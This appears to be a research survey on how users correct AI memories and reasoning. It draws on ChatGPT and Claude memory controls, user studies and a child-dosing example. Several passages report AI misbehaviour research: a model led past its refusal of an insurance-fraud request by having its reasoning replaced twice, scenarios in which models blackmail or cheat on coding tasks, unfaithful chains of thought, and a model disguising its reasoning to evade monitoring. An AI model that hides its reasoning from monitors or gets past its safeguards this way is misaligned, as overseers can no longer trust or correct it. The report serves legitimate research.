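Every entry in MemPrompt came from a user's correction, but an automatically updated profile may contain things the user never said, so the user also has to check for wrong inferences. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but that a wrong inference is harder to see and can shape every later answer. This is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement, but Ella's supposed allergy shows why it is plausible.

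### What ChatGPT and Claude let users change

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes controls that vary by plan, region and platform. Anthropic describes Claude's controls in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Between them, users can act at every step of a memory's life:

| Step | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Ask it to remember something, or use a temporary chat that creates no memories | Ask it to remember something, or use an incognito chat that creates no memories |
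| Storage | Correct the memory summary or a saved memory | Read and edit individual topics |
| Selection | Choose "Don't mention this again", or mark a source as not relevant | Pause memory |
| Use in an answer | Check the sources under the answer | Follow citations to earlier chats |
| Deletion | Delete the memory and every source that repeats it | Delete a topic, or reset all memory |

Anthropic also lets users turn off memory for a single chat, but only at the start. This would suit the parent's question about the cousin if the parent expected the mix-up.

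ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may leave things out, while Anthropic says that users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic. Anthropic also says that a correction to one topic applies to every later conversation. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026), it gives the example of a company's old name, which the user needs to correct only once. These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and neither page includes measurements of how reliably corrections work. Editing a topic doesn't change the old chats behind it, which Claude can still search.

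Claude's default settings would probably have stopped it from saving the false allergy. Unless the user opts in, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, and Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as an example of what opting in would add. Users who do opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, so the parent would have a chance to catch the error. But if Ella really were allergic to penicillin, Claude wouldn't remember that by default either.

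OpenAI says that "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place, though users could easily mistake it for deletion. It is unclear from this description whether the information can still influence an answer that never mentions it. This matters for the parent because the ear-infection answer went wrong without mentioning an allergy.

Deleting a conversation may not delete what the system remembers from it. In Claude's older memory system, deleting a chat also removed its contents from memory, but in the current one, the memories remain until the user deletes them separately. The current system also writes memories during the chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes a pause at the end when a user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

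### When the display leaves something out

Below a personalised answer, ChatGPT may list sources such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. The memory summary can also omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

A user who assumes the list of sources is complete may trust an answer that relied on false information. Suppose the parent checks the sources under the ear-infection answer and sees only Ella's date of birth and an old chat about fevers. Both are correct, so the parent concludes that the answer rests on correct information, although the false allergy shaped it too. If the allergy were listed, the parent could correct it, but its absence is little evidence that the answer didn't use it.

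The error can also affect what the system retrieves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use memories to write a better web search, such as by adding a user's dietary preferences to a search for restaurants. It might likewise search for ear-infection treatments for children with a penicillin allergy. Even if the pages it found were all accurate and the citations genuine, the answer would still be wrong for Ella.

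Some systems show users when they are using memory. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation. In September 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer, praised this because he wanted to know what was going into the prompt. He contrasted it with ChatGPT, which at the time added details of earlier conversations automatically. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for past context when that context is likely to improve a response.

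An incomplete display also makes deletion harder. OpenAI tells users that to remove a memory fully, they must delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They must also remove the information from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files in the Library and connected apps such as Gmail. By the time the user tries to delete it, Ella's false allergy could be in the chat about her cousin, the first draft of the nursery form and an email to the nursery.

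An error could return if any copy of it remains. OpenAI says that if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that are still in the history. Correcting a false inference with a new statement ("Ella has no allergies; the rash was her cousin's") may therefore be safer than deletion alone, because it gives the system information that counters the old chat. Neither company reports testing which works better.

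### What users want, and what they find

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly young students, about memory in language models, with ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only for one conversation, while others thought their chats went into the model's training data. Several said they didn't know how it worked, and one, an AI researcher, had never used it.

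Interviewees complained of memories that were wrong or that came up in the wrong context. One found that old questions about combustion kept affecting answers about unrelated coursework. Another said that the model kept changing code to fit the first set of requirements, and that only starting "a completely new environment" fixed this. Since a fresh start worked, the old requirements may have been earlier in the same conversation rather than in stored memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the memories people described weren't the kind they were studying.

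Interviewees also found it hard to see how memories arose and which ones the system used. They wanted to approve new memories, edit or delete individual ones and choose which to use for a task. One suggested a warning when new information was about to replace a stored memory, with a choice to accept it or not. (People who built their own emotional-support chatbots in a field study by Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), *Customizing Emotional Support*, also asked for adjustable memory settings.)

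Products have since added some of these controls. One interviewee complained that ChatGPT announced memory updates but never showed which memories it had used. The sources display now partly does this. The same person had never opened the page for managing memories. Interviews like these can't show whether people would use the controls they say they want.

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. It used these incidents to define 15 categories, including health, money, family, emotional vulnerability and negative self-image. It also introduced FENCE, a filter that lets users choose which categories of conversation to keep out of the system's memory. The system can still use the information in the current conversation.

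Fifteen people tried two versions of a chat app, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants. One version let them inspect and delete memories afterwards. The other had the same controls plus FENCE. Each participant worked through a fictional scenario modelled on something they had once wanted an AI to forget, and rated each version:

| Median rating | Ordinary controls | With FENCE | Participants who rated FENCE higher / same / lower |
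|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Mental effort (lower is easier) | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 |

The first three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the drop in mental effort wasn't. Participants said that they had less to monitor with FENCE but had new decisions to make, such as what to protect and when to make an exception.

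Because each participant used both versions, the comparison is better evidence about control than the interviews are. But it can't isolate the effect of control, because FENCE's setup also explained how memory would treat protected conversations, and that explanation alone could have improved people's understanding. The study also had only 15 participants and one short session, and it tested keeping information out of memory rather than correcting it.

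With the ordinary controls, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories, even though they had been asked to deal with information they didn't want kept. Seven told the chatbot to forget the information and never opened the settings, as a parent might do with Ella's allergy. Two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to test it. The chatbot replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the reply. The participants were using an unfamiliar app, so regular users of a product might do better.

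Higher trust in FENCE didn't depend on a measured record of accuracy. Xu and colleagues separately tested the model that sorts conversations into categories on 1,300 messages, more than half of them synthetic. The model caught 82% of the labels the researchers assigned, but a missed label can let private information into memory. About a third of the labels it applied were wrong, which can keep useful information out of memory.

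FENCE can exclude too much even when the labels are correct, because it blocks whole conversations. With health protected, the system would never have recorded a false allergy from the chat about the cousin's rash. But if the parent had mentioned Ella's date of birth only in a chat about her fever, the system wouldn't have recorded her date of birth either, and the next question about paracetamol could again bring back the adult dose.

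## How can a user change the model's reasoning before it answers?

Correct passages and memories don't guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to reason from them. Suppose the prompt for Ella's question now contains the children's leaflet, her current weight of 16 kg and, lower down, the adult leaflet. The model might still take the figure from the adult leaflet and write "the maximum single dose is one gram" in its reasoning. A parent who saw that line before the answer arrived could delete it.

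This can work because a language model computes the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, the probability of that answer is

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, r, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The reasoning appears in every factor, so replacing $r$ with an edited version $r'$ can change the probability of every word in the answer. In an invented example, the probability that the model recommends one gram might fall from 0.90 to 0.15 when the parent changes the original line to "Ella is four, so the adult maximum doesn't apply". But the adult leaflet is still in $x$, and if the model relies mostly on it, the same edit might lower the probability only to 0.80.

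If the model had already written "so one gram is safe" after the edited line, and the system keeps that text, the model receives two contradictory statements. The system can avoid this by discarding everything after the edit and letting the model continue from there, but this also discards any later reasoning that was sound.

### Editing, adding and planning

A user can intervene in the reasoning in several ways, which change different pieces of text:

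| What the user does | In Ella's case | What the model then works from |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the reasoning | Replaces the line about one gram | Its earlier text, with the parent's line in place of its own |
| Adds an instruction during the run | Types "she is four" | Its earlier reasoning, plus a new message from the user |
| Edits a plan | Inserts "check dose by weight" | A corrected list of steps, before it has done most of the reasoning |
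| Edits a summary of the reasoning | Rewords "checked the maximum dose" | The original reasoning, unless the system feeds the summary back in |

An added instruction reaches the model as the user's words, and developers train models to follow those. An edited line looks like something the model wrote itself. The model may therefore build on it without question, or it may reconsider it, as reasoning models often do with their own earlier lines. (Correcting a finished answer in place relies on the same principle, but by then the model has already committed itself.)

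### Hippo: reasoning as a tree

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people edit a model's reasoning directly. Hippo uses DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public, so outside developers can run the model and control the text it continues from.

In one example, a user asks where to travel during spring break. R1 writes its reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o, tags the topics and subtopics in that text. Hippo draws these as a tree. A node about beach destinations might have a node about quieter beaches beneath it. The nodes appear one at a time, and each branch is completed before the next one starts.

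The user can reword a node, delete it with everything beneath it, regenerate it, or type a prompt that adds a new node. Hippo also pauses for the user's input. An early version paused at every node, which demanded too much attention. In the later version, GPT-4o flags only the places where the user could add something, such as a line of R1's reasoning about what the user's budget might be. Similar questions from different branches still frustrated people, so Hippo compares the embedding of each new question with those of earlier ones and drops near-duplicates. Users can also skip a question.

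Once the user has finished editing, Hippo sends R1 the original question and the edited reasoning, placed where R1's own reasoning would normally go. R1 then writes its answer, continuing from the edited reasoning. GPT-4o matches the sentences of the answer to nodes in the tree, and when the user hovers over a sentence, Hippo highlights the matching nodes.

The pauses would help Ella's parent if R1 wrote "I'm not sure how old Ella is". They might not help if R1 assumed she was an adult, because GPT-4o looks for uncertainty, preferences and personal experience, and a flat statement about the maximum dose contains none of these. The parent would then have to spot the error without a pause to draw attention to it.

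### What 16 people made of it

Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a version that showed R1's reasoning as ordinary text. Users could edit the text in that version too, so the comparison tests the tree and the pauses rather than the ability to edit. Each of the 16 participants used both versions, with a different dilemma in each. One was about parents who are struggling with their finances because of cognitive decline but don't want help, and the other was about a friend who takes advantage of the participant's hospitality. Afterwards, participants rated each version on seven-point scales:

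| Average rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Clarity of the layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Likelihood of future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
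| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equivalent. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first five differences are significant. But making nine comparisons raises the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this (a threshold of about 0.006), only the differences in control and making sense of the topics remain significant.

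The higher rating for control may come more from the pauses than from the editing tools. Every participant responded when Hippo asked for input, but they rarely changed the tree unprompted. With the plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions, while the rest deleted text or changed nothing. One said they knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start. Another participant, though, took the frequent pauses for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

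The average for caution doesn't show how participants differed. Seven were more cautious with Hippo's answer than with the other version's, seven were less cautious, and two saw no difference. One of the less cautious participants said they trusted the answer to align with their feedback because they had worked on the reasoning. It is reasonable to expect the model to use the feedback, but the feedback could still be wrong.

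All nine ratings are self-reports, and neither dilemma has a correct answer, so the study can't show whether Hippo led to better decisions. Pang and colleagues didn't systematically analyse how R1 responded to the edits, but they do describe one participant who told Hippo that their friend tended to "gaslight a little" and was delighted when the answer included advice for dealing with this. R1 might have given the same advice if the detail had been in the original question, so the example doesn't show that editing the reasoning has any advantage over rewording the question.

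### Criticality: approving each step

In Hippo, a user edits reasoning that the model has already written. In *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026), the system writes its reasoning in stages so that the user can correct each stage before the next begins. The system is designed for decisions based on a long document. In the paper's example, a computer science student uploads a 290-page report on the future of jobs and asks which field to enter.

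Criticality starts by stating its interpretation of the student's goal, which the student can edit before continuing. It then lists the key questions, assumptions, perspectives and concepts, compares the options in a table, and ends with the conclusions and their consequences. These stages come from the Paul-Elder framework for teaching critical thinking. Criticality also rates each stage on nine standards, including clarity and fairness, and suggests fixes. For example, if it rates the goal as too vague, it suggests more precise wording that the student can accept or reject.

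For each assumption, the system searches the report and classifies the passages it finds on a five-level scale, from strong support to strong contradiction. It switches off assumptions that the report contradicts or doesn't sufficiently support. In the example, it switches off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills. The student reads the contradicting passage, decides that his situation is different and switches the assumption back on. Only items that are switched on go into the next stage.

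When a student switches off an assumption, the system generates the next stage from text that leaves it out. The effects of an edit are therefore more predictable than in Hippo, where a reworded node may sit beside other nodes that still rely on the old wording. The model could still reintroduce a switched-off assumption from its training.

Chang, Srinivasan and Palani tested Criticality by giving 13 people two decisions to make from documents. Each participant used Criticality for one and ChatGPT 5 Pro for the other, and wrote a rationale for each decision. Participants often preferred Criticality and could steer and repair its reasoning as it went along. Raters who didn't know which system a participant had used also judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better.

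This is stronger evidence than Hippo's questionnaires because the raters were not the users themselves. But they rated how well people justified a decision, and a well-argued rationale can support a bad choice. Criticality also ends by writing a summary with reasons, trade-offs and linked evidence, which could have improved the rationales even for participants who edited nothing. The two systems differed in many other ways too, including the links to evidence and the comparison table, so the result can't be credited to editing alone.

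### Steering ChatGPT while it works

ChatGPT offers a simpler control by letting users add an instruction while the model is still working. *ChatGPT now lets users add context to live queries without restarting* (Fla, 2025) reported an early form in November 2025, for long-running tasks such as deep research and GPT-5 Pro queries. According to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*, users clicked "Update" in the sidebar and typed the new information, and the system continued without restarting.

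In March 2026, OpenAI built this into GPT-5.4 Thinking. For longer and more complex questions, the model first outlines its approach, and the user can add instructions or change its direction before the answer is complete. The feature launched first on the website and the Android app. Ella's parent might read "I'll look up the maximum dose of paracetamol and how often it can be given" in the outline and add "for a four-year-old", instead of waiting for an answer about adults and correcting it.

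OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the same control for the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a setting for how much GPT-6, which came to ordinary chats in October 2026, thinks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add to the answer as it finds more. In GPT-6 Pro, several agents can work on different parts of a task at once. Users can follow their progress and open each completed task to see what the agent did.

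An early answer gives the user something specific to react to. A parent who sees "up to one gram" while the system is still working can object sooner, but may miss a correction a minute later if they stop reading there.

OpenAI says that letting users give GPT-5.4 instructions mid-response brings the final output closer to what they need. Its announcement of the model includes scores for spreadsheets, web research and computer use, but no measurement of how reliably the model follows such instructions. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same instruction at the start of a response, halfway through or after it, and comparing the results.

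### What users see of the reasoning

None of these ChatGPT controls lets the user edit the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. According to Pang and colleagues, users can't edit the reasoning in either ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Hippo could offer editing only because it ran R1 outside DeepSeek's own app. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani describe the internal reasoning of language models in general as typically inaccessible and impossible to change.

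The outline, or preamble, shown before an answer tells the user even less than a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends preambles to developers to shorten the wait before the user sees any text. Willison (2026) quotes the suggested instruction, which asks the model to acknowledge the request and state its first step in one or two sentences. He observes that this makes it feel less like the model has crashed during long tasks. Such a preamble can show that the model has misunderstood the question, but it comes too early to show which leaflet the model will take the dose from.

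### Does the visible reasoning determine the answer?

Full access to the raw chain of thought gives the user control only if the answer depends on that text. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Pang and colleagues say that chains of thought may not be faithful, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

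Unfaithful reasoning can prevent a user from correcting an answer by editing the reasoning in two ways. The reasoning may omit something that shaped the answer, so the user has no line to correct. For example, Ella's false penicillin allergy might lead a model to leave out amoxicillin without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning may also contain a line that had no effect on the answer, so correcting it changes nothing. In the equation above, $P(y \mid x, r')$ is then almost the same as $P(y \mid x, r)$.

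The direct way to test for the second problem is to change the reasoning, leave the prompt alone and see whether the answer changes. One experiment did this with DeepSeek-R1 and two other models in five situations, such as whether a model would resort to blackmail in a simulated workplace or cheat on a programming task. The researchers used three ways of changing the reasoning while the model was writing it:

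| Method | What happened to the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A program watched for certain phrases and replaced them with prepared text | Matched random insertion only on cheating |
| Random insertion | A program added the prepared text at random points, on average once per tenth of the chain | Generally the most effective |
| Regeneration | A program deleted the phrase and had the model rewrite from there until the phrase was gone | Ineffective in all five situations |

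Insertions into the model's reasoning improved results even when the prompt already included the best instruction the researchers could find. So the answers depended on the reasoning to some extent, and editing it produced gains that changing the prompt alone did not.

Regeneration is a basic operation in tools like Hippo, but the researchers found that when a model was already heading towards a behaviour, regenerating a line tended to produce the same intention in different words. A parent who regenerated the line about one gram might get a new sentence with the same dose. Writing the correct line would probably work better, but the parent would have to know what is wrong.

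It is less clear why random insertion worked so well. If the models had been following an argument step by step, a correction should have worked best at the step where the argument went wrong. Since the same text worked at random points, it may have acted as a repeated reminder, much like an extra instruction. If so, an edit can influence the answer without correcting the reasoning the user sees.

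One edit may also not be enough. When the researchers asked R1 for advice on insurance fraud, it decided in its reasoning to refuse. They replaced the refusal with a statement that it would help, but the model reconsidered and refused again. It complied only after they replaced the refusal a second time. The model was right to resist here, but it could return to the adult dose in the same way after the parent had corrected it once, especially with the adult leaflet still in the prompt.

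Sometimes the model's answer contradicted its reasoning. The researchers examined 30 runs in which replacement had failed to make R1 comply with a harmful request. In 83% of them, the program had missed the refusal in the model's reasoning because it was worded differently, so the reasoning and the answer still agreed. In the other 17% (five runs), the edited reasoning pointed towards compliance but the answer didn't follow it. In several cases, the model had carried out the task in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. A language model sorted the runs, and the figures cover only failed ones, so they don't show how often reasoning and answers diverge overall.

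The experiment only loosely resembles a user correcting a fact, because researchers wrote the text in advance to change a model's behaviour and a program inserted it. R1 also dates from early 2025, and newer models may respond differently to edits to their reasoning.

OpenAI has measured a related property it calls chain-of-thought controllability, which is a model's ability to deliberately disguise its reasoning to evade monitoring. It reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking is poor at this, and considers this inability good for safety because people who read the reasoning to detect misbehaviour are less likely to be deceived. However, a model that can't disguise its reasoning may still write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. The same limitation might make steering harder, if a model that can't disguise its reasoning also can't change it as a user asks.

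### When control is only apparent

Editing a line of the model's reasoning gives a user no real control if the answer doesn't depend on that line, and Hippo's interface could make this hard to notice. When the parent hovers over "up to one gram" in the answer, Hippo might highlight the node about the adult maximum, which looks like the cause. But GPT-4o links nodes to parts of the answer by comparing their meanings, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a link doesn't indicate a causal relationship inside the model. The parent could therefore correct the highlighted node and still get the same dose.

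A changed answer can also be misleading, because language models usually choose each token partly at random and can answer the same question differently without any edit. If the model recommends one gram in 90% of runs, a parent who edits the reasoning and runs the model once has a 10% chance of seeing a different answer even if the edit did nothing. To measure an edit's effect, a researcher would have to generate many answers with and without it and compare how often each dose appears.

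Participants in Hippo's study rated their control 1.56 points higher with Hippo than with plain text, but we can't tell from these ratings whether the advantage came mostly from the experience of editing or from the edits' effect on the answer. A study could test this by giving some participants a version of Hippo that secretly discards their edits, much like the sham sliders used in studies of social media feeds. If those participants rated their control almost as highly as the others did, most of the advantage would come from the experience of editing.

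Criticality partly avoids the problem because its stages are inputs to one another, but the model that writes each stage may still give an approved assumption little weight. For Ella's parent, removing the adult leaflet from the prompt would be more reliable than correcting a line of reasoning about it. The model could then no longer copy the one-gram figure from the leaflet, even if its visible reasoning was unfaithful, though it might still reproduce the figure from training.

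## Can users find the mistakes they are meant to correct?

Ella's parent will delete the line about one gram only if they realise it is wrong. Correcting a mistake can require noticing it, finding the step or source that caused it, and knowing what to put in its place. Asking for a new answer only requires noticing a problem. Dropping the adult leaflet also requires tracing the problem to it, and rewriting the line requires knowing the right dose.

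A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The parent might work out that one gram is eight spoonfuls of Ella's syrup and conclude that the figure can't be right, without knowing where it came from.

Users can also see mistakes that aren't there. A parent who deletes a correct line because it looks odd may make the answer worse, so a test of whether users notice mistakes has to include correct reasoning as well as faulty reasoning. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Pang and colleagues' study of Hippo couldn't test whether users could tell correct reasoning from faulty reasoning because its dilemmas had no right answers.

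### A wrong step that reads well

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use a school problem about a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The tiles are six-inch squares, and the question is how many square feet the floor covers. Here is an invented solution:

> The floor has 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. Six inches is half a foot, so each tile covers half a square foot. The area is therefore 200 × 0.5 = 100 square feet.

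The right answer is 50, because a tile with sides of half a foot covers 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 square feet. Both multiplications in the solution are correct, so a reader who checks the arithmetic finds nothing. The mistake is in the one clause that has no calculation to check. Setting out the same solution in rows makes it easier to see:

| Quantity | Worked out from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tiles | 10 × 20 | 200 |
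| Side of one tile | 6 inches ÷ 12 | 0.5 feet |
| Area of one tile | 0.5 feet | 0.5 square feet |
| Area of the floor | 200 × 0.5 square feet | 100 square feet |

In the third row, the model gets an area from a single length, with nothing to multiply it by. The layout makes this mistake easier to notice because it leaves a visible gap where a calculation should be. It would help less if the model had filled the gap with "standard tile size". Structure can also give readers false confidence. A plan at the top that read "count the tiles, find the area of one, multiply" would be correct, but a reader who approved of it might not check how the model carried it out.

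### The same reasoning as text, code or a graph

Zhou and colleagues tested whether layout helps people find mistakes. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four formats and had each review ten solutions to problems like this one. The first format was plain text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with the important numbers in colour. The third resembled a short computer program, and the fourth was a graph whose nodes were quantities and whose edges were the operations connecting them. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

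| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

On both measures of accuracy, all three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text. The differences in speed between pairs of formats weren't significant. (The paper prints an identical test statistic for judging, locating and speed, which is probably a copying error, though the comparisons between pairs have their own figures.)

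The first column of results needs careful interpretation, because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A participant who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about false alarms. The figures for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because a participant who assumed every solution was wrong would still have had to identify the faulty step among four to seven.

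The gain also can't be attributed to the graph alone. The three interactive formats put the problem beside the reasoning and added a summary of its key numbers, which the plain text lacked. Some of the gain may have come from not having to scroll back to the question.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six formats and found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning, one of the simplest, was the easiest to check.

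GPT-5 wrote the solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions to nine of them. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some of which were correct. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct version.

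| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer, without being asked for steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Self-consistency | The majority's reasoning from several attempts, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
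| Least-to-Most | Smaller problems, solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on this problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants liked Plan-and-Solve best, yet those who read it missed the faulty step more than 40% of the time. Lim and colleagues see a similar mismatch in Least-to-Most, which participants most often picked as the best format for locating errors, but which also produced the most false alarms, in which they suspected a correct step. Their choice was reasonable, though, because they did locate 90.5% of the errors in it.

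Readers often missed structure even when it was explicit. On a separate problem, they identified a shift in the reasoning in only 60% of responses to Plan-and-Solve and 64% of responses to Buffer of Thoughts, although both formats mark where the general approach ends and the work begins. Readers also disagreed about which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was no higher than 0.37 for any format.

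These percentages are based on at most 50 judgements per format, divided between faulty and correct versions, because each of the 50 participants checked only one problem. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could therefore come from a handful of answers. The mix of problems also differed between formats, since the researchers planted errors in the factual questions, which had the most text to read, only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts. And because participants saw the same problem six times, they could compare versions to find the odd one out, which a user with a single answer can't do.

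Differences in what each team varied mostly explain the conflict with Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the screen displayed the reasoning. Lim and colleagues had the model reason differently for each format, so the length, wording and number of steps changed too. Their ordinary reasoning also appeared on screen as separate steps, which makes it closer to Zhou's stepped text than to unbroken prose. Both results fit the idea, which neither study tested directly, that splitting reasoning into visible steps helps, while adding a plan or template gives people more to read and more to be suspicious of.

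### From noticing to correcting

Both studies stopped once participants had named the step they thought was wrong. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) also had people correct the mistake. His system breaks the reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, assumptions and a result. A user can click on part of a step to highlight everything it depends on. When the user comments on a faulty step, the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

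Eighty online participants each checked Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to four school maths problems. Two solutions were correct and two contained the model's own errors. Thirty-seven participants, chosen at random, saw the structured reasoning, and the other 43 saw the standard kind.

| Average result | Structured | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
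| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Noticed errors that the user's comment fixed | 36% | 60% |

People found the structured reasoning significantly easier and more useful, but they were no better at judging or correcting the answers. Their average scores on both tasks were lower, though not significantly. Neither group did very well, since half the answers were correct and guessing would have scored 50%.

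The last row excludes everyone who never recognised a mistake. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured reasoning caught at least one of the two errors, compared with 24 of the 43 with standard reasoning. The correction tools therefore could not help most of the structured group. Among those who did notice an error, a correction could fail because the user's comment was wrong or because the model didn't act on a good one, and the average doesn't separate the two.

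Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured solutions may have cancelled out their benefit. In a separate test on the same set of problems, they averaged about 1,090 tokens and the standard ones 345, because a self-contained step has to repeat information that ordinary reasoning leaves out. Zhou and colleagues tested a graph that reorganised a solution without tripling its length.

### When checking costs as much as solving

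Length matters because it affects how much effort checking takes. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

A simple calculation shows what the argument implies. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is wrong, $d$ the probability that a check would catch the error, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of the check. If an error costs nothing to fix once the user has caught it, checking is worthwhile when

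$$p \, d \, L > c$$

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes an hour. A check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. As models improve and errors become rarer, users have less reason to check, so they are more likely to miss the errors that remain.

In Ella's case, $L$ is so large that almost any useful check is worth the time. The difficulty is $d$, because a parent who doesn't know how much paracetamol a child can take may read every line carefully and still miss the mistake.

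Users can also ignore the reasoning and work out the answer themselves. If that takes no longer than checking, the reasoning saves them no time. The students in Zhou's study spent about a minute on each solution, and they could perhaps have solved some of the school problems in the same time. No group worked without the model's reasoning, so the study can't show whether reading it saved time.

Raw reasoning is especially hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as the least comprehensible and most mentally demanding of the kinds they compared. Summaries of it were easier to follow, but models trained on the raw version became more accurate than models trained on the summaries, so text that is good for training a model isn't necessarily easy for a person to check.

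### Problems that people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately removed the option of solving the problem alone. They gave high-school graduates questions from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants would know the basic science but usually couldn't work out the answer. Each of 125 people judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy the researchers report:

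| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by just two, so it seems to have carried some useful information. However, it did not help people reject wrong answers, which users need to be able to do to steer a system. Only the arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a point. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points may be chance.

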